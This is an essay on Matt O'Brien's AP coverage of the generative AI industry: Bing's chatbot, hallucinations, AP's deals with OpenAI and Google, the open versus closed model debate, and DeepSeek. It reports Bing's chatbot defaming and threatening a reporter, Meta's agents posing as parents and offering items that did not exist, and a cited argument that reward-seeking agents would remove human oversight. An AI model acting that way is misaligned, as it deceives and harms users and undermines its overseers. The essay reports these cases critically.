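# Matt O'Brien's Associated Press reporting on the generative AI company race

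## The reporter, the wire service and the first chatbot launches, 2023

Matt O'Brien is a technology writer at the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency whose stories are reprinted by newspapers, broadcasters and websites around the world. Since early 2023 he has covered the contest among OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta to build and sell generative AI, systems that produce text, images, video or computer code on request. Their chatbots use large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce new text. The companies make many safety claims, which are public statements that a product is safe, that a technology is dangerous, or that safety requires some new rule. Because the companies are also selling products and competing with one another, a reporter covering them has to decide how far to trust these claims.

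O'Brien came to AI from business reporting. He covered Google for the San Jose Mercury News before joining AP to report on state government in Rhode Island, according to the Associated Press notice *Matt O'Brien joining AP as state government reporter in RI*. By April 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the current race, he was writing about AI companies' promises. The archive of Insurance Journal, a trade publication that runs AP copy, lists his story on an MIT researcher whose work on biased facial recognition angered Amazon, and another, written with Rachel Lerman, about how real the tech giants' "ethical" AI efforts were.

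O'Brien covers a wide beat. His 2023 stories on the PBS News website include Microsoft's layoffs, its investment in OpenAI, its fight to buy the game maker Activision Blizzard, and the loss of blue check marks on Twitter. A list of his stories at Fortune from the turn of 2026 shows him covering humanoid robots one week and cancelled Caribbean flights the next. He is a wire reporter who also covers general news, and most of his AI stories are short pieces written on the day of the event.

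### How a wire story works

A wire story is a news report that an agency sends to many outlets, each of which may run it whole, cut it or give it a new headline. O'Brien (2025) wrote in *Google signs deal with AP to deliver up-to-date news* that selling journalism to these outlets makes up the bulk of AP's business. When a story develops, AP sends a writethru, an updated version that replaces the earlier one. Websites don't have to replace the old text, so several versions of one story can stay online for years.

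Bylines vary between copies for the same reason. On July 13, 2023, AP reported its own licensing deal with OpenAI. Fortune posted a copy at 4:35 p.m. that credited only the Associated Press (2023). PBS posted its copy at 6:27 p.m. *ChatGPT creator OpenAI signs deal with AP to license news stories* carries O'Brien's (2023) byline there, with a separate line crediting his colleague David Bauder.

Headlines are even less reliable as a guide to the reporter. In August 2023 a Missouri television station ran an O'Brien story under the headline *Chatbots sometimes make things up. Is AI's hallucination problem fixable?* Fortune ran the same text under the headline *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...* (O'Brien, 2023). Fortune's full headline suggests a fix is unlikely and ends with a quotation from the most pessimistic person in the story. Fortune's author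 page for O'Brien is full of long, similarly dramatic headlines, with a "crushing blow" or a judge who "smacks down" a regulator, in a style unlike his own.

A story can be attributed to O'Brien with certainty only if it has his byline or a credit line naming him. In May 2024, AP reported on Jan Leike, who ran a safety team at OpenAI and quit, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Newsday's copy of that report names no reporter, so it is evidence about AP's coverage but can't be reliably credited to O'Brien.

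In August 2023, AP added a chapter on covering AI to its Stylebook, the usage manual that many American newsrooms follow. According to Meir's summary in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, coverage should explain how a system works, how well it performs, whether anyone regulates it, who makes money from it and whom it may hurt. Reporters should not quote a company representative on the power of a product "without providing a check on their assertions". They should also avoid writing only about the far future at the expense of present problems, or using language that gives the systems human characteristics. AP expected to revise the chapter; a committee was meeting monthly on the subject, Fortune (2023) reported. The 2026 edition added entries on AI agents and "AI slop", according to Roush (2026) in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*.

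O'Brien's best-known story of 2023 came out six months before that guidance. It holds up well against most of it.

### The Bing story, February 2023

In the second week of February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same week. In his February 8 article, *AI search engines can now chat with us, but glitches abound*, O'Brien explained why Microsoft was in more of a hurry. Bing was a distant second to Google in many markets and a small part of Microsoft's business, so Microsoft had less to lose if the chatbot went wrong. He quoted Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, telling investment analysts that a "newer and smaller-share player" could keep experimenting. Google had more at stake because it depends on search advertising, and shares in its parent company fell 8% after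 Bard made a factual error about a space telescope.

He also tried the product. Asked for the most important sports event of the previous 24 hours, Bing returned a detailed account of a Super Bowl that nobody had yet played, in which Philadelphia beat Kansas City 31 to 28. (Kansas City won the real game that Sunday.)

A week later, *Is Bing too belligerent?* described a long conversation in which O'Brien asked the chatbot about its errors. Its replies included denials, complaints about earlier news coverage, and a threat to expose him for spreading falsehoods. As he pressed for explanations, the replies grew more hostile. They compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, called him short and ugly with bad teeth, and claimed there was evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. At one point, a toxic answer vanished within seconds, and a "fun fact" about the full name of the cereal mascot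 Cap'n Crunch replaced it.

By then, Microsoft had written in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, that trouble could arise in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". It gave two likely causes: a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most users would never see it.

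O'Brien quoted Microsoft's figure of 15 and, in the same sentence, reported that the chatbot had turned defensive with AP after just a handful of questions about its past mistakes. This check works because Microsoft had given a specific number that anyone with access to the preview could test.

It doesn't prove quite as much as a quick reading suggests, though, because O'Brien gave no count of his questions. The handful led to defensive answers, while the Hitler comparison came at the end of what he called a long-running conversation. AP therefore showed that the defensive answers began well short of 15 questions, but not whether the Hitler comparison did. Microsoft's point about tone also still stands. In *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, a report for the American public broadcaster NPR, Allyn said that the bot turned hostile only after O'Brien asked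 whether Microsoft should pull the plug on it. The AP story omits that question, which would have helped readers judge how much provocation the system needed, even though it is an ordinary question to ask a chatbot that keeps getting facts wrong.

O'Brien asked Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, for an outside judgment. Microsoft had referred in its post to a "style we didn't intend", and Narayanan called it "disingenuous" to treat the failures as just a matter of tone. He said the bot sometimes defamed people, could leave users deeply disturbed and could suggest that they harm others. The murder accusation is a fair example, since it would be just as false and damaging in a polite tone. Narayanan also found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed guardrails, given that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output.

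That last remark relies on a detail that turned out to be wrong. O'Brien had interviewed Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Bing, who said that the company had obtained OpenAI's latest technology more than a year earlier and found it too inaccurate for search. Ribas said it was still not good enough when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The story identifies this technology as GPT-3.5, and says ChatGPT used it too. The name is not part of a quotation, so it is unclear whether Ribas supplied it. On March 14, Microsoft acknowledged that the Bing preview had been running an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, for all of its five weeks, GeekWire reported. Engadget's *Microsoft confirms Bing runs on the new GPT-4 model* specified that the model was GPT-4, not GPT-3.5.

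The correction matters a little because it affects how to explain Bing's insults. If Bing and ChatGPT had shared a model, the insults would suggest that Microsoft had removed protections that already worked. Since Bing ran on a newer model, it is at least as likely that nobody had yet built equivalent protections for it. That would be a different failure, and arguably a worse one, because Microsoft would have released an unfinished model to the public. O'Brien had no way to know about the newer model in February, because Microsoft had not disclosed it.

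The episode made O'Brien a source for other reporters. He told NPR, in the article GBH (2023) carried, that a person can understand the basics of how such a system works and still be "deeply unsettled by some of the crazy and unhinged things it was saying". Narayanan told NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose out to faster competitors, and that it is unclear where to draw the line. He still thought Microsoft had not released the product responsibly.

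Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive who spoke for the company, had no regrets. He described the incidents as a handful among a million testers, and said that lab testing can reveal only so much before customers start using a product. That argument is stronger for what happened to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The same chatbot declared its love for him over a long exchange, and a test team might well have missed that. But it was easy to predict that users would ask a search engine about its mistakes. The million is also a poor denominator, because it counts everyone with access, not just the people who had asked the kind of question O'Brien asked.

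Microsoft then capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. It announced the caps in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, on updates to chat. The company repeated that long sessions confuse the model, and said that most people found their answer within five turns. It did not explain why a problem it had linked to sessions of 15 questions called for a limit of five. The choice fits AP's finding better than Microsoft's account, though a cautious company might have picked a low number regardless. Microsoft later raised the caps in steps to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

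The language of the Bing story falls short of AP's later guidance. O'Brien wrote that after Microsoft declined further comment, "Bing itself agreed to comment", and he printed the chatbot's output as if it were a spokesman's reply, including a request that AP not "cherry-pick the negative examples". It's a good joke, and the output contradicted the earlier conversation in a way worth showing. But the passage treats a text generator as a party to the dispute, which the Stylebook would soon tell reporters not to do.

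### Extinction and fabrication

On May 30, 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), an early copy of the Associated Press story on a New York local news site, carries no reporter's name. O'Brien wrote the full version for AP, with contributions from Frank Bajak and Kelvin Chan, and it compares the statement with a letter from two months earlier. More than 1,000 people had signed that letter, which asked for a six-month pause in AI development, but the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had refused to join. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind laboratory and senior Microsoft officers did sign the May statement, which proposed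 no specific remedy. The comparison shows that the companies were willing to sign a safety statement that required nothing of them at the time.

O'Brien gives one sentence to unnamed critics of such warnings, who complained that talk of extinction hypes the products and distracts from regulating the harm they already do. Dan Hendrycks, whose nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized the statement, then answers at length that society can manage "urgent, ongoing harms" and prepare for later catastrophes too. The two other people O'Brien quoted, the writer Bill McKibben and the Cambridge computer scientist David Krueger, had also backed the statement. Hendrycks's reply is reasonable, and most signers were not selling anything. But the critics had a point about the executives, and no named person in the story makes it.

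The August 2023 story on fabrication is better balanced. It covers chatbots' tendency to state falsehoods fluently, which the industry calls hallucination. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, conceded to O'Brien that no current model was free of it. In New Delhi that June, the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler had asked Altman about invented ingredients in AI-written recipes. Altman predicted that it would take "a year and a half, two years", after which "we won't still talk about these." Shane Orlick, president of the marketing-software firm Jasper, called hallucinations "an added bonus" for customers looking for ideas.

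Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said "This isn't fixable," which Fortune quoted in its headline. She argued that a language model only ever picks a plausible next word, so it makes up everything it produces, and when the result is true, that is "by chance". Bender was claiming partly that some errors will remain, probably in obscure places where readers are less likely to catch them, and Amodei had more or less granted that some would. Her claim that true answers are true by chance is much stronger. It is hard to reconcile with her concession that developers can tune a model to be right more often, because if tuning raises the rate of true answers, their truth is not due to chance. O'Brien quoted people who expected improvement, including Bill Gates, but no one who addressed Bender's reasoning.

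The earliest date in Altman's forecast was the end of 2024. In January 2025 O'Brien was still describing the technology as "prone to spouting errors known as hallucinations", so people had not stopped talking about them by then. O'Brien had ended the 2023 story with Altman's remark to the same Delhi audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

### AP's deals with OpenAI and Google

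In July 2023, three weeks before that story ran, AP made an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI licensed part of AP's text archive, going back to 1985, to train its models, and AP got access to OpenAI's technology and expertise. Neither side disclosed the price. Engadget's *AP and OpenAI enter into two-year partnership to help train algorithmic models* gave the term as two years, citing Axios.

O'Brien himself covered AP's licensing deal with OpenAI. He quoted AP's chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, who was pleased, and two more guarded outsiders. Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University saw the license partly as a hedge for OpenAI, because writers were suing the company over the use of their work and a contract would guarantee it access to some material whatever the courts decided. The analyst Ken Doctor recalled that AP had put its content on the internet for free in the 1990s and that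 many newspapers had followed, which turned out badly for them. Both outsiders raised sensible questions about the news business, but nobody in the story asked how the deal might affect AP's reporting on OpenAI.

AP responded by disclosing the partnership. In the fabrication story, it did so in the main text and noted that OpenAI is paying. Later stories end with a standard disclosure line. In Newsday's copy of the Leike report, the line reads that AP and OpenAI "have a licensing and technology agreement" giving OpenAI access to part of AP's text archives. AP also attached the line to coverage of OpenAI's competitors, including the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

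In January 2025 AP made a second deal, to supply Google's Gemini chatbot with a feed of current news. O'Brien reported that it was Google's first such agreement with a publisher. The price was again undisclosed, and Google would not say whether Gemini would credit AP or link to its articles. Google's *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results* says that AP had supplied information for Google's search engine for years. O'Brien's report also explained that AP wanted the money because the newspaper chains Gannett and McClatchy had said in 2024 that they would stop buying its news.

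The worry about a conflict of interest arises because AP reporters cover the AI race while AP, which needs new income, gets some of it from companies in that race. AP was the first news organization to sign with OpenAI, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and many others followed. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* reported that by mid-2024 some journalists were objecting to their employers' coziness with AI firms.

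With a disclosure line, readers know that the tie exists and can discount what they read. But the line omits how much money is involved, so it is hard to know how much to discount. The wording in the Leike report specifies what OpenAI gets but includes little about what AP gets. That omission has become more significant over time. By July 2026 AP journalists were using OpenAI's technology to scan overnight news, help verify images and search Supreme Court filings, according to OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026). The line also doesn't mention Google. Some readers will never see it, because any outlet may trim a wire story from the bottom.

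Disclosure also can't settle whether the money has changed the coverage. The stories are better evidence, and the early ones are somewhat reassuring. Nineteen days after the OpenAI deal, O'Brien published a piece in which an expert called the main defect of OpenAI's product unfixable and the company's chief executive joked about not trusting it. The Leike report led with a departing insider's attack on the company. Subtler influence, such as an editor not assigning a story, wouldn't be visible in published copy. The fairest test is probably to compare AP's coverage of OpenAI and Google with its coverage of companies that don't pay it. O'Brien's later stories, beginning with the dispute over whether companies should publish their models, offer plenty of material for that.

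Some funders other than AI companies also have an interest. In February 2024, AP took grants from the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to expand its reporting on AI, as Roush (2024) noted in *AP to expand coverage of artificial intelligence*. OpenAI has argued that such funding should be disclosed. Roush (2025), citing the news site Semafor, reported that the company complained to NBC News about a story by a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks and figured in the story, provided part of the center's funding. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the story.

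## Open and closed models, December 2023 to 2024

On December 5, 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes an "open science" approach to AI. Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and several universities and startups joined them. In *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, O'Brien (2023) used the launch to explain a split in the industry over whether companies should release their models to the public.

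Open and closed models differ mainly in whether the maker publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its maker's service. O'Brien put Meta and IBM in the open camp, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the closed one.

O'Brien begins by noting that tech leaders call for regulation while lobbying for rules that favor them. Safety is at the heart of the debate, he writes, "but so is who gets to profit from AI's advances." In the extinction story that May, only unnamed critics had raised the commercial motive. This time O'Brien raises it himself, before quoting anyone, and applies it to both camps. That gives readers a reason to be equally wary of Meta's case for openness and OpenAI's warnings of danger.

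### What counts as open

AP and the companies usually call open models "open-source." O'Brien traces the term to software, where programmers have shared code for decades, letting anyone examine, modify and build on it. He adds that AI involves more than code, and that computer scientists disagree about which parts a company must release and whether it may restrict their use.

O'Brien doesn't mention that Meta's own models don't meet the usual definition of open-source software. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains that definition, which rules out restrictions on what people use the software for. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source, but its license restricted how it could be used, according to MIT Technology Review's *The tech industry can't agree on what open-source AI means*. Training data is a bigger obstacle, because the major companies that released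 models kept theirs back, which limits how far outsiders can study or change the models. Developers could still adapt Llama 2 by training it further on their own data, and many did. Roman Shaposhnik, who runs the AI company Ainekko, wondered whether to call such a model "half-open" or "ajar."

The "open-source" label is worth money. Zuzanna Warso of the nonprofit Open Future told the magazine that the label brings easy publicity, while good training data is an advantage that big firms want to keep. The European Union's AI Act also exempts some open-source projects from its stricter requirements. O'Brien reported in December that negotiators were still debating such an exemption. He also reported that nobody agrees on the definition of "open-source", but he didn't point out that a company that defines the term for itself may therefore escape rules that its rivals have to follow.

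### The arguments on each side

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gives two reasons for keeping models closed. He says there are obvious "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". He also worries that a future system could have "mind-bendingly powerful" capabilities that would make it too dangerous to release, and imagines one that has learned to start its own biological laboratory. Sutskever's safety argument is a little more credible because he volunteered the commercial motive, which executives rarely do. But if the danger lay in later systems, OpenAI was keeping its 2023 models closed at least partly for business reasons.

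David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a longtime critic of Meta's social media practices, argue against open models because people can misuse them. Harris says that people could already use AI to ramp up disinformation during elections, and compares publishing a model to sharing the physics behind the atomic bomb. Carlton says it is "completely irresponsible" to deploy these models to the public without guardrails. Neither argument shows that publishing a model's weights adds to the harm, since a closed chatbot can write disinformation too. Near the end of the story, O'Brien quotes President Biden's executive order on AI for one such added harm, that people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

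Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accuses OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would protect their models and concentrate their power. He says scientists who talk about doomsday give arguments to people who want to ban open research. He argues that if AI is going to hold all human knowledge and culture, everyone should be able to contribute to it.

Chris Padilla, who leads IBM's government affairs team, makes a similar charge of regulatory capture, or bending public rules to suit a private interest. He says Microsoft spent decades opposing open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office, and is doing it again.

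Padilla may well be right about Microsoft's motives, but a self-interested warning can still be true. LeCun's point about concentrated power is a real argument for openness. Neither addresses Sutskever's hypothetical, though, and it would have been useful to know whether IBM or Meta would publish a model that could run a biological laboratory.

### Who speaks in the December story

IBM is the best represented company in the story. Darío Gil, its research director, told AP in an interview before the launch that open AI is not "locked in a barrel", and Padilla also speaks for the company. LeCun's remarks come from his posts on X. OpenAI's case is drawn from what Sutskever said eight months earlier in a video interview hosted by Stanford. The story quotes nobody from Google or Microsoft, and O'Brien doesn't mention asking them. IBJ's *Meta, IBM create industrywide AI alliance to share technology*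 notes that OpenAI had just fired and rehired its chief executive. That may be why OpenAI offered nobody to interview, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft, which faces the most specific accusation in the story, isn't quoted.

The sourcing favors the open camp on motive, because its members make charges that nobody answers. It favors the closed camp on safety, because Harris and Carlton had no model to sell, while everyone who defends openness works for IBM or Meta. An independent defender of openness shouldn't have been hard to find, since several universities had just joined the alliance.

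O'Brien also left out the open camp's claim about safety. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said in a statement that IBJ quoted that open development lets more people "work on safety". Without that claim, readers could easily conclude that the closed camp cares about safety and the open camp about innovation.

Fortune's headline makes the imbalance worse by presenting Google and Microsoft as parties to a fight in a story that quotes neither company. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, ran the story under O'Brien's byline with a more accurate headline, *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed*.

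OpenAI was by then AP's licensing partner, but the story does not obviously favor the company. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes the profit motive, and its rivals' attacks go unanswered. Fortune's copy has no line disclosing the partnership, and it is unclear whether AP left it out or Fortune cut it.

### Who decides when AGI arrives

In April 2024, *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (O'Brien, 2024) covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of system that Sutskever had worried about. AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had quit Google to warn about the technology's dangers, called AGI "a serious, though ill-defined, concept".

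OpenAI had its own definition of AGI, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its nonprofit board would decide when the company had built one. Microsoft's right to sell OpenAI's technology covered only what came before AGI, so that decision would also cut off OpenAI's biggest partner. O'Brien found these terms in OpenAI's published account of its governance. They let one party to a contract make the scientific judgment that would limit the other's rights. He doesn't discuss how this might influence the board. OpenAI would have a reason to declare AGI early if it wanted to leave the deal, and a reason to wait if it still needed Microsoft.

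O'Brien again covers both the dangers of AI and companies' commercial interests. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher, had just published a paper in the journal Science on AI agents that plan far ahead. In it, he argues that an advanced system trained to maximize a reward has a strong incentive to take people "out of the loop" if they might withhold that reward. Cohen said that such agents did not exist yet and that governments "only know what these companies decide to tell them". Jiaxuan You of the University of Illinois said that announcing AGI as a goal helps a company recruit researchers.

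Meta had announced its own AGI goal that January. O'Brien reports the goal but not Meta's pledge to make its AGI open source, which MIT Technology Review noted. The omission is a pity because Meta was promising to release just the sort of system that Sutskever thought too dangerous to release.

### Meta's chatbots on Facebook

On April 18, 2024, Meta released two versions of Llama 3 and built the system into its assistant on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. O'Brien reported in *Meta's newest AI model beats some peers* that Meta's AI agents were confusing Facebook users by posing as people.

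Newsday ran a longer version. In a private group for Manhattan mothers, the agent claimed to have a child in the city's schools, then apologized when members objected. In a forum near Boston for swapping unwanted items, it offered a "gently used" camera and an air conditioner, neither of which existed. Members had shown AP the exchanges. According to Facebook's help page, the agent may answer a question if nobody else does within an hour, and the Boston offer appeared exactly one hour after the user's post. Clegg said in an interview that he didn't know about the Manhattan exchange. Meta said in a written statement that the technology may not always respond as intended, "which is the same for all generative AI systems".

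Publishing the weights had little to do with these failures, because Meta was running the agent on its own platform and could have changed or removed it at any time. They show that a company can lose track of its own product even when it has full control. A more likely cause is a change Clegg described in his interview. He said that some people had found Llama 2 "a little stiff and sanctimonious" and that Meta had loosened its successor.

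The Newsday copy also wrongly describes parameters as a measure of how much data a system is trained on. Parameters are the system's weights, as the December story correctly explained.

### The White House report

Biden's executive order gave the Commerce Department until July 2024 to recommend a policy on open models. In February 2024, the department asked for public comment. Alan Davidson, who ran its National Telecommunications and Information Administration, told reporters that "there are gradients of openness", according to the Associated Press' *White House wades into debate on 'open' versus 'closed' artificial intelligence systems* (2024). A notice from the standards organization NISO, *White House Seeks Input on Closed vs. Open AI Systems* (2024), credits that report to O'Brien.

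NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) starts from marginal risk, the extra danger that open weights add beyond what closed models, search engines and other technology already pose. Open weights add some risk because users can strip out safeguards by retraining the model, the developer can't see what they do with it, and nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. But the same access lets academics study safety without building their own model, and lets a hospital or bank use AI without sending its data to anyone.

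NTIA then looked for evidence that the extra danger was large, and mostly found uncertainty. It concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It said the extra danger from cyberattacks was unclear. It decided that the evidence was not enough to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have stopped researchers from gathering the missing evidence.

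So NTIA recommended that the government monitor AI by testing the best closed models. Open models tend to match them within months or years, and the government could use that delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", to decide whether to act. NTIA acknowledged that proof of danger might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. Size was also a poor guide to capability. The order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion, beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests.

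O'Brien covered the report on July 30 in *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024). He quotes the report's finding that "current evidence is not sufficient" to warrant restrictions but omits the other half, that the evidence couldn't rule out future restrictions either. The omission does little harm, because he also reports the call for monitoring and the headline includes "for now". He opens by saying the White House was "coming out in favor" of open-source AI, which is stronger than the report but close to how NTIA (2024) described its recommendations in a fact sheet that day.

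A bigger problem is that the story includes no critic. Davidson is the only person O'Brien interviewed for it, and nobody asks him what happens if the evidence comes too late. Senator JD Vance, then Donald Trump's running mate, appears as another supporter of open models. The monitoring was in doubt from the start because O'Brien and Sarah Parvini reported the same day that Trump's campaign would repeal the order behind the report, according to the story list on Fortune's *Matt O'Brien* page.

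### How the camps moved

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong open model in January 2025. By mid-2026, companies were no longer divided into the open and closed camps of 2023. OpenAI and Google had open models but kept their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. By July 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was defending open models, less than three years after IBM had accused Microsoft of raising fears about them.

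According to news reports that July, OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking limits. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the two companies had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A rule against distillation would restrict how a rival builds a model, but it wouldn't by itself stop anyone from publishing weights. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models, though his denial covers only himself. His colleague Dean Ball, responding to the Chinese model Kimi K3, warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". The phrase suggests he was worried about ownership at least as much as safety.

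Meta changed its approach to open models twice in 2026. In April it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) called "a clean break" from Llama. On August 10 it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay warning against leaving advanced AI in a few hands.

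O'Brien's colleague Kelvin Chan covered the essay for AP in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), which ABC News ran. Chan calls Meta a longtime proponent of open-sourcing and doesn't mention that it had closed Muse Spark four months earlier. He also writes that developers would get a way to "access" the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, which could also describe a closed model. Ars Technica reported more clearly that Meta had promised to release the weights.

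Meta delivered Muse Spark's weights on October 15. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that "limited commercial terms" apply and that many developers can use the model for free. But three days earlier, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta had introduced a new series as its most capable. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that customers reach Muse Wonder through Meta's programming interface or its coding product, and that only subscribers to the coding product get the Full version. Meta could not have called the weaker Spark the most capable open American model if Wonder's weights were public, so it was no longer publishing the weights of its best models.

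Market position explains most of this. In 2024 Meta made its money from advertising and was building AI mainly for its own social networks, so giving away model weights cost it few sales. Zuckerberg also told investors that open software often becomes an industry standard, which would help Meta's products. By late 2026 Meta was selling access to its models and keeping the best ones closed. Microsoft can now earn money by hosting other companies' open models, and Muse Spark Open is available on its platform.

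It is harder to rule out that OpenAI acted on principle. Releasing weaker models and withholding the strongest is consistent with Sutskever's safety argument, but it would also protect the company's sales. Meta's behavior is better evidence that the safety argument has some force. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and checked the model against risk thresholds before release. Setting such thresholds means accepting that some models could be too dangerous to publish, which neither LeCun nor Padilla conceded in the December story.

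The open and closed camps were also less distinct than O'Brien's story suggested. By July 2024 NTIA listed Google and Microsoft beside Meta among the developers that had released weights, "though not always their most advanced models". By October 2026 Meta, Google and OpenAI had all released weights for some models, though not always their most advanced ones.

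## The DeepSeek shock, January 2025

On January 27, 2025, a chatbot from DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, China, was the most downloaded free app on Apple's iPhone store. The same day, shares in Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, fell 17%, erasing $589 billion in value, a stock market record according to Fortune (2025). O'Brien wrote AP's explainer on how the two events were connected.

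DeepSeek had released two open models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20. V3 is a general-purpose large language model. R1 builds on V3 and works through a problem step by step before answering, which the industry calls reasoning. DeepSeek alarmed investors because it seemed to have caught up with American companies at a fraction of the cost. O'Brien wrote that this, "if true", called into question the huge sums those companies planned to spend on data centers and chips. Meta and Microsoft had each committed at least $65 billion for the year. But he added that "hype and misconceptions" were also causing confusion. He quoted Stacy Rasgon, who follows chipmakers for the research firm Bernstein and called the models "fantastic" but said "they aren't miracles either".

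### Three versions in one day

AP rewrote the explainer at least twice. In *What is DeepSeek?*, the copy PBS posted at 4:51 p.m., O'Brien (2025) reports that Nvidia was down 18%. The market had closed by then, so the number probably dates from earlier in the day's trading. By 6:29 p.m. New York time, the trade site Broadband Breakfast had posted a second version, *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI Company Upending the Stock Market?* (Associated Press, 2025), which corrects the fall to 17% and adds a paragraph on DeepSeek's chips and a section on how R1 works.

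The longest version, which GBH carried, also has Trump's reaction. He called the news "positive", if accurate, because "you won't be spending as much and you'll get the same result". O'Brien added that DeepSeek's progress might undermine the $500 billion investment by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that Trump had just promoted at the White House. The Manila Bulletin ran the same text with a byline, as O'Brien (2025), in *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market?*

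PBS readers therefore got a story about rivalry with China that barely touched on the technology. Their version also didn't have two mistakes that AP introduced in the later additions, one about export controls and the other about how R1 works.

### Sputnik and export controls

The longest version quotes six sources: Rasgon, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Trump, Nvidia, and Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND. Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that set off the space race in 1957. O'Brien notes that Andreessen had advised Trump on technology and had warned that overregulation would let China get ahead, so readers can see that the comparison supports a policy Andreessen already wanted.

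Allen said that the innovation was real but "the timing of the release is political in nature". He compared it to the Chinese company Huawei's release of a new phone in 2023, during talks over American export controls. He argued that China wants to show that the controls are futile. That is a plausible motive for the Chinese government, but O'Brien gives no evidence that the government chose DeepSeek's release date.

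Nobody in the story speaks for DeepSeek, and O'Brien doesn't mention asking the company. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That remark would have been useful in the story because it suggests that Liang wasn't trying to prove that the bans don't work.

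O'Brien reports that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chips, "which are not banned in China". Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first American export controls, but the United States later tightened them. From October 23, 2023, Nvidia needed a license to sell the chip to China, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

This mistake affects the argument about export controls. If Chinese companies could still buy H800s freely, R1 would suggest that they could keep up using only the chips Washington allowed. But DeepSeek probably got its H800s before the 2023 rule, as Dario Amodei pointed out that same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, so R1 is little evidence of whether the tighter rule works. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was campaigning for stricter controls, but the date of the rule is a matter of record.

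It is still unclear whether DeepSeek also had banned chips. In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that the company had obtained "large volumes" of the more powerful H100 after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to a Reuters report that CTV News ran.

The explainer also doesn't discuss whether it was safe to release R1's weights. The White House report that O'Brien had covered six months earlier relied on a delay in which the government could test the best closed models before open ones caught up. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, so the delay for reasoning models was about four months. O'Brien reports that R1 was cheaper than o1 and quotes Heim on how quickly a Chinese company had come close, but neither he nor anyone he quotes asks whether the government tested anything in those months.

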